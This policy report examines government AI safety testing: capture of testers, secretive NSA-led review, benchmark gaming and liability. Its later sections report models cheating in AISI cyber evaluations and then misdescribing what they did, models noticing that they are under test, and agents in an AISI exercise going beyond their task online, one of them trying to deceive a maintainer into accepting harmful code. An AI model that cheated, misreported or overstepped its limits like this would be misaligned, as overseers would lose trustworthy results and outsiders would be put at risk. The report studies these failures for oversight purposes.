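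Needing half as many specialists is a real advantage for a government that can hire some but not enough, though it doesn't help much if the government can't hire any. A mandate also gives the regulator less control over which specialists it needs, because each developer may use a different method and the regulator has to understand them all. Requiring every developer to run at least one common test would make checking easier.

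Governments can also share the work. AISI agreed to collaborate on AI safety with Australia's institute in May 2026 and with Germany's government in June. A country with ten good testers could use British tools and have its testers focus on judging the results, though it would still need developers to give it access.

### Whether AI makes government tools cheaper

AI agents can now write much of the code for a test, which could help governments that struggle to hire engineers. Civil service pay scales limit salaries but not spending on AI, so an agency that can't compete for more programmers may be able to give the ones it has a great deal of automated help. AISI has already used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform.

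Faster programming doesn't speed up every part of making a test, though. A hypothetical test might need ten months of staff time, with five spent on programming and five on expert questions, trial runs and checking. If AI makes the programming five times as fast, the total falls to six months. But if faster AI progress also means that each test lasts six months instead of a year, the agency needs two tests a year, which take 12 months of staff time. That is two months more than it spent before, even though each test takes 40% less staff time.

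The savings should be largest for harnesses, sandboxes and tools that search logs, because these are mostly code. The savings will probably be smallest for classified biology tests, where a few experts with security clearances have to decide what counts as dangerous help and whether the model's answer provides it.

Developers are likely to gain more from using AI than governments overall, because they can use their newest models before anyone else and have more money to spend on running them. Government agencies may have to wait even after a release. IFP notes that CISA, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after it came out, and the America First Policy Institute complains that procurement rules slow the adoption of new AI tools.

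However, a government only has to produce tests that won't be trivial for the next model, not match a developer's whole research effort. It could narrow the gap by asking for access agreements that let its testers examine an unreleased model and also use it to help build those tests.

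## Capture by firms and control by politicians

A public institute that relies on a developer for early access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Over time it may serve the companies it tests instead of the public, which is known as capture. It also answers to the government of the day, which may suppress findings it dislikes or use the institute against a company it dislikes. Guarding against one of these dangers can make the other worse, because an institute with no ties to industry depends more on the politicians who fund it.

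### How developers can influence a public tester

Developers can influence AISI and CAISI most directly through access, since both institutes test unreleased models largely by invitation. As with METR, a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and an institute that expects this may soften its wording. Outsiders would struggle to notice the softened wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

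Shared staff are harder to avoid. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, and many will want to do so again. Officials on the short "tours of duty" that the White House science director favours would soon need another job. An institute could bar new recruits from judging their former employer's models for a year or two, but a small team might then have nobody left who understands those models.

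CAISI's agreements with developers also cover joint research on AI security, according to Axios. Joint research can produce useful tools, such as the nuclear filter, but officials who helped design a safeguard may be slow to report that it doesn't work.

Finally, developers can help write the rules. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the US government's framework for testing frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Consulting the companies whose models will be tested makes sense, but the White House would not disclose who else had seen the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it suited those three companies better than their rivals.

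### The capture charge against Amodei's plan

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The plan would require audits and put evaluators inside developers. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He also argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

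The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. If complying costs $15 million a year whatever the developer's size, that is 0.075% of sales for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, but 30% for one with $50 million.

One answer is to exempt small companies. A Lawfare commentary notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare young companies that aren't working at the frontier. Under the Great American AI Act's $500 million revenue threshold, the company with $50 million in sales would pay nothing, and one just over the threshold would pay 3%.

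VandeHei and Allen give a different answer, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and strip out their safeguards. If they are right, exempting the makers of small models leaves a gap, but if the law covers them, Sacks is right about the cost. A threshold based on what a model can do would handle this better than one based on revenue, but someone would have to test the small models to see which ones crossed it.

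On social media, Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that power must either go to a few companies and politicians through regulation or be spread widely without it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving government the power to block dangerous models but warns against overly broad regulatory power.

People who distrust Amodei disagree about whether there should be more regulation or less, so his motives can't settle the argument. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei, whose company is winning the AI race, but thinks the danger lies in leaving the industry to regulate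 itself.

### Telling capture from cooperation

Meetings, shared staff and joint papers are all consistent with honest cooperation. Evidence of capture would have to come from what the tester does when its findings threaten a developer's interests. The most useful signs would be:

- **Changes to drafts.** A developer that corrects a factual error is cooperating. If its comments nearly always make a finding milder or a threshold easier to meet, the tester has probably started to serve it.
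- **Access after criticism.** If a developer gives a tester less time with its next model after a harsh report, and the tester's later reports become milder, access is probably affecting the findings.
- **The timing of new thresholds.** A limit that rises just before a favoured developer's model would cross it is suspicious, unless the tester can point to new evidence.
- **Equal treatment.** A tester should apply the same settings and publish the same level of detail for every developer.

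Outsiders can check these signs only if the tester keeps records and eventually publishes them. AISI does well on the available evidence, since it has found weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But those weaknesses appear in the developers' own safety documents, and a developer may be happy to describe a problem it has already fixed. A stronger sign of independence would be a developer publicly disputing an AISI report and still giving AISI the same access to its next model.

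### The United States in 2026

In April 2026 Chris Fall became director of CAISI, replacing Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. Axios reported that Burns had to leave after four days but gave no reason. The episode invites suspicion of both capture, because Burns came from a leading developer, and political control, because Burns was removed within a week.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things:

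1. **A classified benchmark.** The agencies would measure models' cyber abilities and set the level at which one counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. **A voluntary framework.** Developers could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government up to 30 days with it before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners.

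The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult and doesn't mention CAISI. It also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

The following week, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

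Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected on June 30 in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

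Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still didn't have a permanent director at the end of September.

The White House said on August 3 that the testing framework was complete. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. The framework isn't, but it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its work depends on.

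The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group's lead lawyer called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

Since then, control has moved further towards the intelligence agencies. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the SI Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). On December 6 VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models.

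A developer may therefore find it hard to refuse a review that is voluntary on paper. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer can't use it to challenge a delay.

Anthropic has particular reason to worry. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, now judges Anthropic's models against a secret standard. Its judgments may be purely technical, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

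### The Kimi K3 assessment

On July 23, about six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It came out a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before the company planned to let people download it.

The assessment shows that the halt either wasn't a complete ban or had ended by then. The first seems more likely, because the halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, and they hadn't yet finished the framework. Officials may have made an exception for a foreign model, or for work with an ally that could have published the results itself.

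The choice of which model to assess also matters. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the assessment did not name. CAISI had earlier reported that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, lagged behind leading American models. These findings may well be accurate, and businesses need them when deciding whether to use a Chinese model. But if a government publishes results mainly when they favor its own country's companies, readers will start to trust those results less. That pattern could come from political direction or from capture, since it suits both the administration and American developers.

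### The case for keeping results secret

The government has a good reason for some of this secrecy. The halt reportedly came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker can learn from a detailed report which model to use, which tasks it does well and which safeguards fail. Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

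Events in December strengthened this argument. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA later issued a public warning and guidance on upgrading encryption. Publishing the details months earlier could have helped attackers before anyone had time to prepare.

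This is a good reason to hide test questions, methods of attack and some results. It is a much weaker reason to hide the framework, which the White House didn't classify. The government could, without helping hackers, publish who makes each decision, how long a review takes, how a developer can appeal and how many models it has delayed. It could also publish overall scores, as the Kimi K3 assessment did. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

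### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows how its codebreaking can damage trust in its technical advice.

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several approved generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together or multiplied by a whole number. It works like this:

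1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by s to get its next secret number.
3. An ordinary observer can't work back from the output to s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q.
4. That person can multiply the output point, s × Q, by d. The result is s × P, which gives the generator's next secret number and so all its later output.

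The output leaves out 16 bits of each number, but a computer can try every possibility very quickly because there are at most 65,536.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described this weakness in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of planting it, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013 The New York Times reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its only editor. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from the standard in 2015. Nobody has published d, so there is no public proof that the NSA had it.

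Intruders also exploited the weakness by changing Q in Juniper Networks' firewall software, which let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

The distrust spread to the NSA's other work. When the agency proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, experts from several American allies opposed them. Reuters reported in 2017 that some cited Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason, although nobody had found a hidden weakness in either cipher. The standards body dropped both from the planned standard in 2018.

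An AI tester inside an intelligence agency would face similar doubts. Suppose the NSA delays a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The delay would look the same whether the agency wanted to give companies time to fix the flaws or to use them first. Foreign governments would have even less reason than Americans to trust the decision, which makes an NSA verdict less useful as a shared standard.

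### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | Against capture by developers | Against control by politicians | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in law | Can give the tester secure funding and a right of access | Can stop ministers dismissing a director over an unwelcome finding | A later legislature or a court can remove it |
| Open code | Rivals can spot a test that favours one developer | Others can keep using the code if the government abandons it | Doesn't cover secret questions or unpublished results |
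| Outside review | People with no stake in the result can check it | Reviewers can say publicly that they disagree | Reviewers may need clearances or access from developers |
| Separate bodies to set and apply the test | A developer has to influence both | An agency can't quietly change the standard for one model | Both may answer to the same president |

The bill to establish CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop officials from ordering it not to publish. A better law would require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment by a deadline, and to explain any omission to Congress in a classified annex. Protecting the director's job may be less reliable, because in 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed the president to remove members of independent agencies while their legal challenges continued.

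AISI lacks this kind of protection too. It is part of a government department, and ministers changed its name and narrowed its focus to security in February 2025. Its relative freedom depends on continued political support.

Open code let people trust SELinux without trusting the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG shows that openness isn't enough if nobody has to respond to criticism. Its design was public, and outsiders found the problem within about a year, but the algorithm stayed in the standard for years afterwards. An outside panel later advised NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. For AI, requiring the tester to answer a serious published criticism within a few months would be a small burden.

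The order has the NSA's director both set the test and apply it, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that this leaves nobody with relevant expertise in a position to catch errors. The Federation proposes using research centres as assessors and having NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Published criteria would help against both capture by firms and control by politicians. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without such criteria officials could give it to their friends, or developers could steer it to their best customers.

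No single safeguard would have been enough in 2026. A legal duty to publish would have done the most to address the halt at CAISI. Splitting the NSA's roles with a second body would have done more to address secret decisions on individual models, but only if that body were outside the president's control or could report to Congress.

### Whether mandates avoid these dangers

Requiring developers to build the tools removes some of the risk. A government that doesn't run the tests can't order its own testers to hide the results, and California's law requires developers to publish a report with each new model whether or not the governor approves. A mandate can also give the regulator a legal right of access, so a developer can't punish criticism by withholding its next model.

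But much of the same danger applies to whoever writes and enforces the rule. Sacks made his charge of capture against a proposed mandate, and a developer that can't influence a public tester can still lobby for a threshold that its own model meets. Politicians can also enforce a rule selectively, by investigating a company that has criticised them and granting another an extension.

A mandate makes interference easier to see if its terms are public. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of cyber tasks. To help a developer whose model scored 25%, the government would have to raise the limit openly or explain why it had ignored the score. If the threshold were classified, the government could raise the limit or ignore the score without anyone outside noticing.

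This advantage shrinks under a management-based rule. An official can reject one developer's safety plan and accept a similar one from a rival, and both decisions may look reasonable. Published reasons and a right of appeal would therefore matter more than they would under a numerical limit. They would also improve the current American arrangement, in which the government can reportedly hold back a model without telling the public.

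## Published or secret tests: gaming and shared errors

If a regulator publishes its test questions, outsiders can check them for mistakes and every developer can run them. But developers can also train their models to pass them, and then a good score means little. Secret questions are harder to train for, but fewer people can spot mistakes in them. The US government has classified its cyber benchmark and the European Commission is buying tests that developers won't see, so both depend on a few insiders to catch errors.

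### How scores mislead

A model may have seen the answers to a published test during training, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older solutions.

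A partial leak can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 200-question test without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to 50 of the questions. It gets those 50 right, plus 60 of the other 150, and scores 55%.

Developers can also try many versions of a model and report the best. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the strongest. Some of the resulting gain is luck. If 27 equally good models each took a separate set of 200 questions, with the standard error of 3.4 points calculated earlier, the best would score about 7 points too high on average.

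Whether a developer wants a high or low score depends on the test. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the developer wants a high score, and training on the published requests makes the safeguards look better than they are. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer wants a low score, but leaked answers make the model look more dangerous than it is. A dishonest developer would instead train the model to fail, which is easier if the developer knows the questions.

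Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, says there is now direct evidence that frontier models can tell when they are in a test and what it is for. Keeping questions secret gives only limited protection, because a model can notice that a question looks like part of a test even if it has never seen that question before.

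### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time, though nobody had prompted it to. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

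The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor that can miss cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating.

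These figures count attempts to cheat. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, successful cheating has not inflated any of these results. CAISI searched its own past tests for successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that it accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating.

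Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

Cheating by a model can make a test result almost useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 50% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. Readers know how unreliable the estimate is only because METR published all three, and OpenAI had to approve the post first. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

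Testers make mistakes too. AISI set up one of its cyber tasks wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model it was testing repeatedly tried to cheat, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An impossible task looks the same in a table of scores as one that the model is too weak to solve. Outsiders might spot such a fault if the test is published, but if it is secret, everybody depends on the tester to find it.

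### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect a government emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

The agency tested cars indoors on rollers, using a standard driving cycle that every carmaker knew. Volkswagen's software monitored the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The agency wrote in its violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that these inputs "precisely track" the official procedure. When the inputs matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

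Road tests exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that advises governments, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California.

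Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times, another exceeded it by 5 to 20 times, and a third mostly stayed within it. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the first two were Volkswagens.

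The two Volkswagens also comfortably passed the standard cycle at California's own laboratory. Using a second government laboratory did not help detect the gaming, because it ran the same test.

Regulators confronted Volkswagen with evidence in May 2014, and a recall later that year made little difference. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The company later pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

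The EPA already had the equipment for road tests but used it on heavy trucks, which produce far more pollution in total than diesel cars. In September 2015 it told carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions, as well as on the standard cycle (Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Chris Grundler, the official in charge, said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). Carmakers could still design for the published test, but they could no longer count on it being the only one.

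An AI regulator could combine published and unannounced tests in the same way, but it would have more trouble interpreting a gap between the results. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, whereas a model can adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to, as Gasser and colleagues point out.

### When three tests share one mistake

Suppose three testers examine a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

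0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Tests are independent if one test missing the danger makes the others no more likely to miss it. They are not independent if all three testers use the same flawed harness. If every miss comes from a single fault, such as a setting that stops the model too early, the joint miss rate of the three tests is 20%.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fault in the shared harness hides the danger 10% of the time. When it doesn't, each test still has its own independent 11.1% chance of a miss, which brings each test's total to 20%. The chance that all three miss is then:

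0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%

| Arrangement | Chance that all three miss | Missed out of 1,000 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent tests | 0.8% | 8 |
| Two tests share a harness, and the third uses a separate one | 2.2% | 22 |
| All three share a harness, which causes half of each test's misses | 10.1% | 101 |
| All three share a harness, which causes every miss | 20% | 200 |

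The second row uses the same numbers as the third, but one tester uses a harness that someone else wrote, with an independent 10% fault rate. This removes nearly four-fifths of the joint misses. At the invented prices used earlier, a second harness would cost $9 million over five years.

AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo all use Inspect, so a fault in it could mislead British and American officials and two of the main independent evaluators at once. But having many users makes a fault easier to find, especially when they can all read the code. The risk of a shared fault is therefore a reason to repeat some important tests on a different harness, but not to give up Inspect.

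Separate software doesn't guarantee independence. Three testers with three harnesses will still make the same errors if they use the same leaked questions, set the same low token budget or face a model that recognises all their tests. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the shared guidance for government testers, doesn't cover how they should build their evaluations, which leaves them free to use the different methods that independence requires.

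Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and one flag is enough to delay a release, about 14% of safe models will face a delay.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main weakness | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Open harness with private questions | Questions can leak during testing | The state or an outside evaluator, but not the developer being tested |
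| Rotating questions | New questions may be harder or easier than old ones | Anyone independent with steady funding |
| Several toolmakers | Higher cost and more false alarms | A mandate to hire evaluators that use different tools, or public grants |
| Random audits | Auditors need skill and access | A mandate can provide access, and the state or licensed auditors can do the checking |
| Monitoring after release | It may find a danger too late | A mandate on developers |

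None of these requires the state to write software. The strongest case for the state building its own tools is for private test questions that draw on classified information, and even then someone else can supply the test harness.

#### Keeping questions private

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, and NIST's face-recognition tests work roughly like this. Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content, because developers can learn to exploit a known formula. A government can still publish a test harness's general scoring code if it keeps the marking guide for each question private.

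Private questions can leak because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. UK AISI has called for guarantees that developers won't do so. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August that relies on cryptography instead of a promise. Outside groups tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without letting Google see the questions, some of which came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The system also kept the model confidential, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

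NIST's voluntary testing programme avoids this risk because developers send their models to NIST, which publishes the results. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists quantum dots, genomics and video events as the first subjects, so the programme's results won't yet show much about dangerous abilities. Frontier developers may also be reluctant to hand over their most valuable files.

A tester can let outsiders look for mistakes without revealing the whole test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests publishing the records for a representative sample of tasks and holding back the rest. By reading other testers' published records, CAISI itself discovered that it had been giving models internet access on a common programming benchmark when others hadn't.

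#### Replacing questions and checking at random

If a tester replaces 50 of its 200 questions every three months, each question lasts a year and the tester has to write 200 new ones annually. Rotation also helps the tester detect leaks. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, it may have been trained on the old ones. To check that the new questions aren't just harder, the tester can give both sets to a model trained before either existed. Gasser and colleagues would go further and have every major set of tests expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should.

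Random audits can catch a developer that alters its own results. If a developer has tampered with 5% of several thousand test records, an auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. The auditor still has to recognise the tampering and needs every record to choose from, so random audits depend more on legal force than on government software.

#### Watching models in use

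Testing before release gets far more money and attention than monitoring afterwards, according to a March 2026 NIST report that Gasser and colleagues cite. A mandate suits monitoring well because developers hold the records of how people use their models. The United States already requires makers of heavy diesel engines to test them in use and submit the data. EPA publishes some of it in *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*.

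An AI developer could similarly report how often its filter let through dangerous requests from real users, and a regulator could check a random sample. This wouldn't work for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer never sees those requests.

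## Who is liable when a safety tool fails

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI found no resulting harm, but a government body's safety test had put strangers at risk. If anyone had been harmed, it isn't obvious whom they could have sued.

### What happened at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. In the worst case, the agent tried to get harmful code into public software by deceiving one of its maintainers, but a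 maintainer refused to accept the code.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they went online without breaking out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters to see how much the models could do, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed.

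AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and its security team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI also accepted that it had once judged open internet access a tolerable risk and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. In an October 23 follow-up, AISI (2026) repeated that the incident had caused no real-world harm. AISI had also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. In mid-November, AISI's list of posts didn't include the review, though METR could publish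 it elsewhere.

No lawsuit or legal finding against AISI appears to have followed. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions none in its account of the incident, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Their absence is unsurprising because a negligence claim requires damage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, including how to support those affected. The statement contained no liability rule or compensation scheme.

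### Four failures

Harm to a stranger during testing is one of four ways a safety tool can go wrong, and each has different victims.

| Failure | If the state builds and runs the tool | If a mandate leaves the tool to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A test passes a dangerous model | People the model harms can sue the developer over the model, but usually have a weak claim against the state | They can sue the developer over the model and use its careless testing as evidence |
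| A test wrongly delays a safe model | The developer can challenge the decision, but will rarely recover lost profits | The developer bears the loss, unless it can recover some from an outside tester under their contract |
| Testing harms a stranger | The stranger can sue the state where the law allows it | The stranger can sue the developer, its contractor or both |
| A required component has a flaw | The state may be immune, and the developer may argue that it had no choice | The developer chose the component, so victims can sue the developer |

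Developers have the least hope of compensation for a wrongful delay. In 2001, the European Commission blocked a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand, and a court later annulled the decision. Schneider asked for about €1.7 billion in damages. After years of litigation it got €50,000, because the EU's top court held that most of its loss didn't follow directly from the Commission's error. British and American courts are also reluctant to award lost profits against a regulator. A developer's practical remedy is a quick appeal, which can end the delay.

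The other three failures can injure people who had no say in the testing, and their chances of compensation vary widely by country.

### Suing the US government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives up part of the federal government's sovereign immunity, making the United States liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. Claimants must first file a claim with the agency, generally within two years, and can't get a jury trial or punitive damages.

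The Act has a large exception for discretionary functions, which covers choices that involve judgment and rest on public policy. It applies even if an official used that judgment badly. Three Supreme Court cases show roughly where it ends:

- **Indian Towing (1955).** A tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out, and water damaged the cargo. The Court let the owners' claim proceed. The Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working.
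- **Varig (1984).** A fire in a Boeing 707's lavatory led to more than 120 deaths near Paris. The owners and families said that federal inspectors had certified the aircraft without checking that its waste bin met the fire rules. The Court rejected the claims, because the agency had deliberately chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work, and how to spend its limited inspection time was a policy choice.
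- **Berkovitz (1988).** A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without required safety data and had released a batch that failed the standards. The Court let the case go ahead, because an official has no discretion to ignore a binding instruction.

Berkovitz turned these rulings into a two-part test. A court first asks whether the official had a choice, and then whether that kind of choice involves public policy.

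Suppose CAISI had run AISI's July test. The decision to allow internet access would probably count as discretionary, since it involved weighing realism against risk. If a binding CAISI rule had required someone to watch each run and nobody had, the exception wouldn't apply. The misconfigured tasks would be harder to classify. A claimant would call them ordinary carelessness, like an official's bad driving, which the Court has said the exception doesn't cover.

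This gives agencies an awkward incentive to keep safety guidance vague, because a precise, compulsory manual reduces the tester's discretion and makes the tester easier to sue. Congress could remove the incentive by writing the most important precautions into law.

Someone harmed by a model that CAISI had passed would struggle to win a lawsuit against the government. The agency would cite Varig if it had chosen to test only some of the model's abilities. A business that lost money after buying the model because of CAISI's report would face another exception, for misrepresentation. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied that exception to reject a claim by a couple who had bought a house after a careless federal inspection and appraisal overstated its value.

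Victims abroad have even less recourse, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the exclusion applies even if the negligence took place in the United States. An AI agent can easily reach computers in other countries, so the same failure could harm someone in Texas, who could bring a claim under the Act, and someone in Toronto, who could not.

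### When a contractor wrote the tool

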